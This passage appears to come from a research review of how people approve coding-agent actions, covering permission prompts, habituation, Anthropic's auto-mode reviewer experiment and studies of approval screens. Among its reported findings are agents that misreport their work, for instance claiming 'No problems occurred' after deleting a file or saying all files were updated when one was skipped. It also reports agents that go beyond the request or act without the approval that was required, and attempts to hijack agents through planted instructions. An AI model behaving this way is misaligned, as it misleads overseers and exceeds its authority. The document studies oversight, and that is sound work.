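Six of the eight steps are critical tasks, because failing at any of them could lead to the loss of customers' documents. Noticing the prompt isn't critical here, since the agent does nothing until it gets an answer. Recalling the task isn't critical either, because a developer who understood that the script would delete customers' documents would refuse it whatever the original request was. Recall would become critical if the danger depended on the request. For example, deleting a database table could be disastrous unless the task called for it.

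The last step determines most of the loss in the example, but it is easy to leave out of an analysis because it comes after the developer has answered the prompt. The developer can restore 3,940 documents from the backup if they notice the mistake the same afternoon, but none if they notice it the next morning.

The table assumes that the agent runs exactly what the prompt displays, although the action shown can differ from the action executed.

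*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) uses a similar table for an imaginary AI system that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. It lists the ways each exchange between controller and machine could fail, then traces the causes and effects of each failure. In one example, a controller who can't understand a recommendation in the time available may ignore it, even if it is good, or follow it without understanding it. Similarly, at step 4, a developer who can't tell what a script does may approve it anyway, or may refuse a harmless script and leave the build broken. This section's table has no rows for wrongful denials, which a full analysis would need.

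### Why the usual checks point to "yes"

Salerno and colleagues provide much of the evidence for the causes in the table. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same habits appeared more widely. The 107 who answered the questions about permissions could select several habits. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, 32% checked the named file, 25% focused on the command or title, and 21% approved by default.

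Someone who checks only the file name in the example will see `cleanup.sh`, and someone who checks only the title will see a description that matches the request. Even reading the whole prompt is not enough, because the word "uploads" doesn't appear in it. But a careful reader might notice that the command runs a script, and open the script.

Practitioners in the survey also described sensible rules for when to take more care. Of these practitioners, 77% checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, 64% did the same for unexpected requests, and 67% were less likely to agree to requests that didn't fit the task. These rules don't help much here. The developer asked for a clean-up and the agent proposes one, so the request is expected and seems to fit. The developer will realize that it deletes something, but has no reason to think that anyone needs the files.

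Reading a command often isn't enough to tell what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command that deletes old build files and builds again. A separate file in the project determines what it deletes. The prompt would look the same in both of their sample projects, but in one the command deletes only the build folder, while in the other it deletes the source code and the project's history.

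*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests five questions to ask before approving a command that someone else wrote, including which files, account or host it affects and whether it is reversible. Those two are the right questions for steps 4 and 6, but the developer in the example would have to leave the prompt to answer them. On some Claude Code prompts, pressing Ctrl+E explains the command and its risk without running it. An explanation would help here only if it took account of what the script contains and how the folder is currently being used.

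At step 5, developers may be more alert to work they didn't request than to danger. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 51% said they intervened when an agent changed more than they had asked for, and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The questions covered intervention in general, not answers to prompts, but the results suggest that a heading such as "Not part of your request" might get more attention than another red warning.

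An agent can also exceed a request without exceeding its permissions. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, but the agent changed others as well. The agent in this section's example may have permission to delete anything on the server, so a prompt that checked only for permission would miss the problem.

Reversibility is hard to judge because it depends on facts outside the command, such as when the last backup ran. One interviewee was wary of deletions, preferred to do them personally, and relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes. In the example, these would recover most of the documents, but not the 60 newest. Among the reports in Zhong and colleagues' collection that described whether the user could recover, 40% involved total or partial permanent loss, and another 29% involved a recovery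 that took substantial effort. People probably report bad losses more often than minor ones, so these percentages don't apply to deletions in general.

### What the answers allow the operator to express

The three answers in the example resemble those in real products. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. All but ChatGPT's agent mode had users choose from a fixed list of options. The proposed systems varied more. Six let users write permissions in ordinary language, and two let them build rules from set parts.

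With a fixed list of answers, the developer can't select "yes, but leave `uploads` alone". The closest option is to refuse and explain. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, denying a request with a comment that proposes a safer alternative is often the fastest way forward. But the developer must first know what to object to, and a tired developer may prefer the answer that takes a single keypress.

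A plain "no" can be ambiguous too. One practitioner in the study by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the work. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. In the example, an agent that received a "no" might reasonably look for another way to free disk space, such as deleting the three folders one at a time. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Here, a person could rule out the whole approach with "do not delete anything in `uploads`, by any method".

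Answer 2 causes a different problem because it creates a standing rule, which covers future actions as well as this one. The developer may choose it only to avoid another interruption that afternoon. Michael and Roesner found that once Claude Cowork had permission to delete files in a folder, the app offered no way to withdraw it. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones still had it when the user reopened them. Only six of the 21 research proposals clearly let people change or revoke a permission later. A designer who offers such an answer should also provide a visible list of standing rules and a way to remove them.

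The table also applies only when a prompt appears. Michael and Roesner set Claude's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026. A draft email does little harm, but people who choose that setting will reasonably assume, if they see no prompt, that Claude has done nothing that needs approval. Better prompt wording would not correct that assumption, because they never see the prompt.

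Michael and Roesner found that the five products tended either to ask for approval very often or to leave decisions to an automatic reviewer that users could barely see or control. They argue that frequent prompts can give people the appearance of control but little actual control. They examined the products but did not observe other people using them, so their study supports the table's claims about interfaces better than its claims about behavior.

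### Finding out what the script did

After the script has run, the developer needs an accurate account of what it deleted, but the agent may not have one. In one of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent stated "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

One reason is that the software around the model may not record the effects of commands. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes the instructions for a tool that an agent uses to run commands. According to these instructions, the software does not track which files a command has changed, so the agent should run `git status` afterwards. In the example, `git status` would not show that the documents were missing, because Git was not tracking them.

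Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited agents' actions, although 58% of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed wanted persistent information or audit logs. A complete log alone might not help, since 42% of those practitioners sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because they lacked time, were tired, or had too much to read. For step 8, "Deleted 4,000 files from `uploads`" would be more useful than a long record with the same fact somewhere in the middle.

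### Choosing among the design measures

The device makers' ranking puts safe design first. An agent that cleans up build files doesn't usually need permission to delete customers' documents. Removing that permission would protect the documents even if the developer failed at every step in the table. The company could also repair the script, but that wouldn't protect the documents from another faulty script.

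The next best option is to hold deletions back until someone confirms them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that does this. The agent works as though its changes have taken effect, but the original files stay in place until the user reviews and accepts the changes. They tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In eight, the agent noticed and undid the damage, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision.

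In the example, the website could keep using the documents while the developer reviewed a list of what the script had tried to delete. Steps 4 and 6 would become much easier, because the developer could inspect an effect instead of predicting it. However, the disk would stay full until the developer accepted the changes. The method also can't reverse effects that leave the computer, such as an email the agent has sent or a password it has disclosed.

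A preview of a command's effects would keep the approval prompt but put better information in it. The evidence for previews comes from tests in which an AI model, rather than a person, approved the commands. Wu, Chen and their coauthors built a system called Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project's working environment, gives the model a short report of what happened, and then keeps or discards the result. They tested it on 102 dangerous tasks in which the code behind an ordinary command deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Each dangerous task had a harmless twin with the same request and command, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the twins.

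The twins matter because an approver could have prevented the harm just by refusing more often. In Wu and colleagues' analysis, approvers that saw only the text blocked dangerous commands and their harmless twins alike. Showing approvers the observed effects reduced both the harm and the false alarms, but showing them predicted effects reduced only the harm. This is a reason to be cautious about previews that an AI model writes without running the command.

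People might benefit less from previews than the model did, because they can skip a preview just as they skip a command. In the survey of 203 developers, those who inspected code diffs were less likely to approve destructive or privileged commands without close review, which is indirect evidence that previews help. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but careful people may just be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review commands closely. The researchers list the benefit of previews as a hypothesis for others to test.

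The preview also has to be short. A clean-up may delete thousands of build files, and a reader could miss the `uploads` folder at the bottom of an alphabetical list. Caper's reports are about 99% smaller than the raw record of what a command did, and they group files by folder when the report grows too long. A prompt for a person would need to be shorter still, and could put the unexpected folder first.

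Warnings and training rank last, and the survey gives little reason to move them up. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. Knowing about such problems wasn't associated with closer checking in this survey, though it probably doesn't make people careless.

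### Why the table has no column for probability

The analysis identifies errors that could happen and gives reasons to expect them, but it can't show how often each one happens. A designer therefore can't tell from the table whether more developers would fail at step 4 or step 7, or how many unsafe approvals a preview would prevent.

The survey percentages can't be used as error rates. The finding that 34% of practitioners say they skim requests doesn't show what share of requests they skim, or what share of harmful requests get through. People may also misjudge their own habits. Even if their reports are accurate, approval without close review isn't necessarily an error, since a quick "yes" to a familiar, low-risk command can be reasonable.

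*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes two methods for analysing possible errors in a job. SHERPA breaks the job into small tasks and predicts the errors that people could make in each, much as in the table. THERP, which came from work on nuclear power, also assigns a probability to each error and adjusts it for conditions that affect performance.

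Small changes in such estimates can greatly change the calculated chance of an unsafe approval. Suppose, for simplicity, that failures at steps 3 to 7 are independent and that any one of them leads to an unsafe approval. If each step has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of an unsafe approval is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. If each step has a 10% chance, the result is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. An analyst who had only the table would find both inputs plausible.

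The failures are also unlikely to be independent. A developer who skims the command will probably misjudge its effect too. If the same 10% of developers fail at every step and the rest never fail, the unsafe approval rate is 10%, compared with 41% if each developer has an independent 10% chance of failing at each step. To find the real rate, researchers have to show operators harmful requests and count the approvals.

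## Permission prompts in Claude Code and the fall in attention over a session

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that an automatic reviewer would replace most approval prompts, which the company calls permission prompts. The announcement reports an experiment that showed 1,053 people one dangerous command each and counted the approvals. It also gives figures on how customers answer prompts in their own work. Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product, and the announcement omits several details that affect how much readers can rely on the numbers.

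### How users answer prompts and how they avoid them

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026. Growing fatigue could explain why refusals fell from 7% to 3%. Better models may also have proposed fewer commands that anyone would want to refuse, or the mix of users who see prompts may have changed, since people who had switched to auto mode saw far fewer. Anthropic doesn't say when either figure was measured or which users it covers, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

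Many users have reduced the number of prompts they see by writing allow-rules, standing rules that let certain kinds of commands run without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some of the rules were very broad, with 5% of users allowing any shell command and another 43% allowing any command that starts an interpreter such as Python or Node. An interpreter can run a program that does almost anything, including deleting files, so Anthropic treats these rules as essentially equivalent to allowing everything. It is unclear from the announcement whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote an allow-rule gave the agent a way around the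 prompts; otherwise, about a quarter of all users did.

About 62% of users had ever used "bypass permissions" or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure combines a drastic choice with a mild one, because "don't ask again" may cover a single harmless command. A clearer sign of avoidance is that 25% of interactive sessions start in "bypass permissions". Those sessions produce almost no prompts, so they barely contribute to the 97%.

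People rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let everything run without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but many interruptions had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also can't interrupt in time to stop a command that deletes files in a fraction of a second.

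Evidence from smaller samples also suggests that people use standing rules to avoid prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that, of 16 people asked about their habits before an experiment on such rules, 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts and only three read prompts carefully. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file damage and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these and an uninformative prompt in 31, and some involved both.

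### Why an approval rate is not an error rate

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex. The rate alone can't support that conclusion, because it depends mostly on how many requests are harmless. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. A perfect operator, who refuses only the harmful requests, would approve 99.9%, just 0.1 percentage points less than someone who approves everything without looking.

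More generally, let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *u* the unsafe approval rate, and *d* the share of harmless requests that the operator denies. Then

approval rate = *hu* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*).

When *h* is 0.001, the unsafe approval rate can change the total by at most 0.001, so almost all the variation comes from how people treat harmless requests. The table shows this for four imaginary operators, who each answer 999 harmless requests and one harmful request.

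| What the operator refuses | Approval rate | Unsafe approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the harmful request | 99.9% | 0% |
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| The harmful request and 29 harmless ones | 97% | 0% |
| 30 harmless requests, but not the harmful one | 97% | 100% |

If harm is this rare, an operator who approves 97% of requests is refusing mostly harmless ones. Those refusals aren't necessarily errors, since the operator may prefer another approach.

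Nobody knows what share of requests in Claude Code are harmful. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions that agents took through its API, and judged that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Irreversible actions aren't necessarily harmful, and not all of these agents were coding agents. Still, an operator who refused every irreversible action in that sample and approved the rest would have approved 99.2%. A high approval rate also doesn't prove that users are content. Salerno and colleagues warn that people may keep approving because of fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver.

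Anthropic's better argument is a comparison with plan mode, where users reject 39% of the agent's plans. The contrast suggests that people push back more when they have something substantial to consider. But rejecting a plan is different from refusing a permission request. The option in Anthropic's plan dialog is "No, keep planning", which invites the user to say what to change, and people often turn down a first draft that contains nothing dangerous. A plan also gives the reader more to disagree with. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that plans and diffs present the most information, while most approval prompts in released products show a raw command on one line.

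Even approving a plan can be a slip. Shift+Tab normally exits plan mode, but it approves the plan when the plan dialog is open.

People who engage with an agent's proposal may also be slow to depart from it. Anthropic's randomized trial *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) had 50 professional analysts carry out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. It randomly assigned the option that the agent would favor, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so agreement wasn't an error in itself. The result still makes it risky to assume that users who reject 39% of plans examine the rest independently.

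### One dangerous command per tester

A planted harmful request should always be denied, so its approval rate is an error rate. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also had the automatic reviewer judge the same commands.

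The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked it in 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table follow from these by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
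| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The unsafe approval rate was therefore about 86% for the testers and 11% for the reviewer. This gap is too large to be due to chance. With a sample this large, the margin of error on the testers' 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way.

The table also gives little support to the common hope that a person will catch what the machine misses. Requiring approval from both the testers and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the reviewer stopped alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their errors had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it let through, rather than 6. Perhaps those commands looked less alarming to everyone. The calculation applies to people who also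 have to answer all the routine prompts, and someone who saw only a few difficult cases might do better.

Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, or how often the reviewer would have blocked harmless commands in the same sessions. The reviewer is unlikely to have reached 89% by blocking nearly everything, because the March account reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. There is no such figure for the testers, so the experiment shows how rarely they stopped a dangerous command but not how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones.

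### What changes during a session

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. The rate was about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

The decline is steep, but it accounts for few of the errors. If every tester had done as well as the early group, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. They would still have approved 874, so most of the problem was present near the start and didn't come from fatigue growing during the session.

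Differences between testers may also explain some of the decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures describe different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the software chose at random when to show the command, or whether some people were more likely than others to reach 50 prompts. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, while those who read each command may finish the session before they reach 50. If careful testers always had a 50% chance of catching the command and hasty ones always had a 3% chance, an early group with 30% careful testers would catch 17% of the commands and a late group with 5% careful testers would catch 5%, even though nobody's attention had changed.

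Habituation is still a likely part of the explanation, because researchers have observed it with other kinds of warning. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan, Jenkins and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they looked at repeated security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling with later ones. It fell less when the warnings changed their appearance. Reduced visual processing is a failure of perception in the device makers' sense.

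People can also bring the habit from other software. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were less likely to consent when the wording was polite or the buttons presented the decision as voluntary. The likely reason is that years of license agreements had trained them to accept similar dialogs, and the closer the resemblance, the more blindly they accepted. Many of Anthropic's testers had presumably clicked through thousands of dialogs before their first permission prompt, which may help explain why the early group did so badly.

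But people do heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) covers more than 25 million security warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome during ordinary use. Firefox users continued past a tenth of the warnings about malware and phishing, and Chrome users past a quarter. Firefox users also continued past a third of the warnings about insecure connections. These people were protecting their own computers, and the browser warned them only when it had found a specific reason for concern. In Manual mode, a permission prompt appears when the agent tries to run a command, whether or not anything is wrong with the command. According to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*, Akhawe and Felt advised designers to limit the number of alerts.

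People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they are looking for it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modeled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. An operator who has learned that prompts are nearly always harmless may likewise stop looking sooner.

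Habituation and rarity call for partly different remedies. Changing a prompt's appearance may regain the operator's attention, but it doesn't make harmful requests more common. Removing harmless prompts helps with both problems, because the operator sees fewer prompts and a larger share of them deserve a refusal, but this depends on removing the right ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated payment agents whose users became more likely to approve with each prompt. When the system asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that no longer triggered a prompt. The researchers assumed the rate of fatigue, so the exact percentage means little, but removing useful prompts is dangerous whatever that rate is.

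### From paid testers to people's own projects

The 13.6% is not an estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands at work. The testers had no files of their own at risk, and someone who believes an environment is disposable may approve a deletion that they would hesitate over if the folder held a year of research. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

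Anthropic calls the participants "professional testers" in one place and paid developers in a chart caption, but it does not describe their experience with shell commands. A tester who could not read a command had little basis for refusing it. If many testers were in that position, the results would reflect who was recruited more than fatigue.

The planted commands probably made the task easier than real supervision because they were clearly dangerous, whereas the clean-up script in the earlier example looked like an ordinary part of the job. However, real operators know things about their projects that no tester could know about a staged one, such as which folder customers are using, though this knowledge helps only if the prompt leads them to apply it.

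The announcement mentions no interviews with the 910 people who approved the command, so it doesn't show how many didn't read it, misread it or pressed the key from habit.

The experiment is still good evidence that a stream of routine prompts gives weak protection. Even if developers caught four times as many dangerous commands in their own projects as the testers did in the study, they would still approve nearly half. But the experiment doesn't show how weak the protection is in ordinary work.

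### Automatic review as the default

The new default took effect on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. With version 2.1.283 or later, it also applies to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on other plans, including Enterprise. The documentation still advises against using auto mode in place of reviewing sensitive operations.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. The human operator sees the agent's note beside the command. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer was worse at catching agents that had exceeded their instructions when it also saw the agent's messages and the output of its tools. People might also judge some commands better without the note, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

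The reviewer also makes serious errors. In March it missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) did not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote then that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

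By August the company had strengthened the reviewer, and it reported that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure. It gives results for people on only two of those measures, the experiment and a comparison of real sessions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic's changes. In an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. However, the average success rate of such attacks against the latest Claude models was only 0.09% even in "bypass permissions", so the reviewer had few left to stop. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant permission prompts don't keep people safe, but points to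 the 11% of dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed and asks for more independent confirmation of its resistance to attacks.

To compare real sessions, Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A rating of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database that customers depend on. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

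The main difficulty is that users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all coding but switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm even if users supervise them well.

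The percentages also describe flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. Suppose they flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto sessions. At the published rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions would have involved serious harm, which reverses the ranking. If auto sessions were flagged less often than manual ones, the gap would widen instead. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, so an auto session may contain more actions, and a comparison per action could favor auto mode more than a comparison per session. The field data are therefore compatible with auto mode being safer but add little to the experiment.

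In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. An operator who then sees a prompt hasn't just answered fifty others, which should help, but may not have looked at the session for an hour. The plant operators Bainbridge described had the same trouble when they had to take over without warning.

People who choose to return to manual approval may not notice that some commands still run without a prompt. Auto mode ignores the broad allow-rules that would let commands skip the reviewer, but it leaves them in the user's settings, and they apply again when the user switches to another mode. A developer who once allowed every Python command, and who leaves auto mode to check each step of a risky change, will get no prompt when the agent runs a Python script.

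## Four approval screens for the same agent actions

The commands Anthropic planted in its testers' sessions were clearly dangerous, so anyone who read and understood one could have refused it. Other harmful requests look harmless however carefully the operator reads them. In an invoice example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), an agent asks to send a file to a recipient the user has approved, but its earlier steps have filled the file with data that the user said must not be sent out.

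In one study, 80 people each used one of four approval screens to judge agents' requests, making 960 decisions in total. People who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, compared with 24.2% among those whose screen spelled out the action's consequence. Because the requests came from a fixed set of scenarios, the study comes close to isolating the effect of the screen, but it is too small to estimate the size of that effect precisely.

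### Harm spread across several steps

In a version of the invoice problem with some invented details, a bookkeeper might ask an agent to bill a client for hours worked and say that employees' bank details must stay inside the company. The agent opens the payroll file to find the hours, copies the relevant rows, including bank details, into a spreadsheet, and attaches it to the invoice. It then asks to email the invoice to the client. The agent had permission to read the payroll file and make a spreadsheet, and the client is the right recipient. The email breaks the bookkeeper's rule only because the attachment contains bank details from the payroll file.

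*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes similar failures that occur without an attack. In one, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and no more than $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each within the first limit, but together they come to $270. A checker that evaluates each purchase separately can't catch this, however accurate it is, because no single purchase contains the evidence.

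In another of their examples, an insurer's staff must refer any account with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. An automatic check finds $210,000 and lets the account through, but a later document adds $75,000, which puts the total over the limit. The insurer needs to rerun its existing check on the final figure, the purchasing company needs a running total that nobody keeps, and the bookkeeper needs the attachment's history. The insurance and purchasing cases are illustrations, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

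In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) tested five AI models on 60 requests that broke a company rule. In one type of request, the user asks the agent to read a document that partners may see, then a confidential quarterly report, and then to send an outside partner a summary of both. The models took the forbidden action in 54 to 59 of the 60 cases. Nothing they could see marked the documents as confidential, so the result reflects missing information more than poor judgment.

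An operator would lack the same information. The bookkeeper stated the rule, so a screen could repeat it. In Wu and Gong's cases, the user may have forgotten the rule or never known it, so the screen would have to retrieve it from the company's records.

### What each screen showed

Twenty people used each screen, and each person judged 12 requests, six of which were malicious. The right-hand column below shows each screen applied to the invented invoice.

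| Screen | What it showed | For the invented invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A short description of the next action | "Send the invoice to the client" |
| Arguments | The exact values the agent would use | The client's address and the name of the attachment |
| Log | The user's restriction and a chronological log | The rule about bank details, then each step in order |
| Consequence | The same facts, organized around the result of the action | "This email would send employees' bank details to the client, which you ruled out," with the supporting steps |

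The log and consequence screens contained the same evidence, so any difference in results between them should come from how they presented it. With the log, operators had to work out themselves that data from the payroll file went into the spreadsheet and that the spreadsheet was now the attachment.

Hossain and colleagues call the consequence screen the Cumulative Consent Ledger and base it on four principles. The screen should restate what the user wanted, tie the approval to one exact action, state the combined consequence of the steps so far, and let the operator check every claim. Restating what the user wanted fits what Salerno and colleagues heard from practitioners, who cared whether an action matched their wishes as well as whether the agent had permission to take it.

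The facts on the screen came from a monitor, a separate program that tracks which files and data went into which others. An agent's own account would be a poor substitute. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 10.3% of the reports involved an agent misrepresenting what it had done. One user found that an agent had skipped one of 15 files after reporting that it had updated them all.

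### Fewer unsafe approvals, and slightly fewer harmless ones

Each percentage below is a share of 120 decisions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 55.0% (66) | 91.7% (110) |
| Arguments | 43.3% (52) | 90.0% (108) |
| Log | 32.5% (39) | 87.5% (105) |
| Consequence | 24.2% (29) | 85.8% (103) |

Most of the improvement came with the log screen, which gave people more evidence. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the description screen and the log screen, and by another 8.3 points when the same evidence was organized around the consequence. The log screen was also the first to show the restriction, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. A reminder of the rule might have produced much of the drop without any log, and it would be much easier to provide.

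People using the consequence screen also understood the requests better and decided faster than those using the log, so their lower unsafe approval rate didn't come from spending longer on each request. But speed and accuracy don't always improve together. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

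The last step, from log to consequence, is the least certain. After statistical adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 90% probability that the consequence screen leads to fewer unsafe approvals than the log, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

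The consequence screen brought no improvement for violations that depended on several intermediate steps, which is disappointing because these are the main reason to build one. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may compress too much when data has passed through several files. They propose a small diagram of the data's path or a step-by-step derivation. The study may also have had too few of these cases to detect a modest gain.

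### Telling requests apart or refusing more of them

People using the consequence screen refused more unsafe requests, but they also refused more harmless ones (17 of 120, compared with 10 on the description screen). Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well people tell unsafe requests from harmless ones and how readily they refuse requests of either kind.

The theory assumes that every request arouses some degree of suspicion. Unsafe requests arouse more on average, but some harmless requests arouse more than some unsafe ones. Operators refuse a request when their suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion. Refusing an unsafe request is a hit, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. Operators who lower the criterion get more of both. To get more hits without more false alarms, they have to become better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones.

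Sensitivity, written *d′* ("d prime"), measures that ability. It is the difference between the operator's average suspicion of unsafe requests and of harmless ones, in standard deviations. A *d′* of zero means the operator can't tell the two apart. A second measure, *c*, gives the position of the criterion. It is zero when the operator favors neither answer, positive when they lean toward approving, and negative when they lean toward refusing.

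Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*)) / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, because half the curve lies below its midpoint.

On the description screen, people refused 54 of the 120 unsafe requests and 10 of the 120 harmless ones, so *H* is 0.450 and *F* is 0.083. The corresponding z values are −0.126 and −1.383. Therefore

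*d′* = −0.126 − (−1.383) = 1.257

*c* = −(−0.126 − 1.383) / 2 = 0.754

On the consequence screen, *H* is 0.758 and *F* is 0.142, with z values of 0.701 and −1.073. This gives a *d′* of 1.774 and a *c* of 0.186.

| Screen | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Arguments | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
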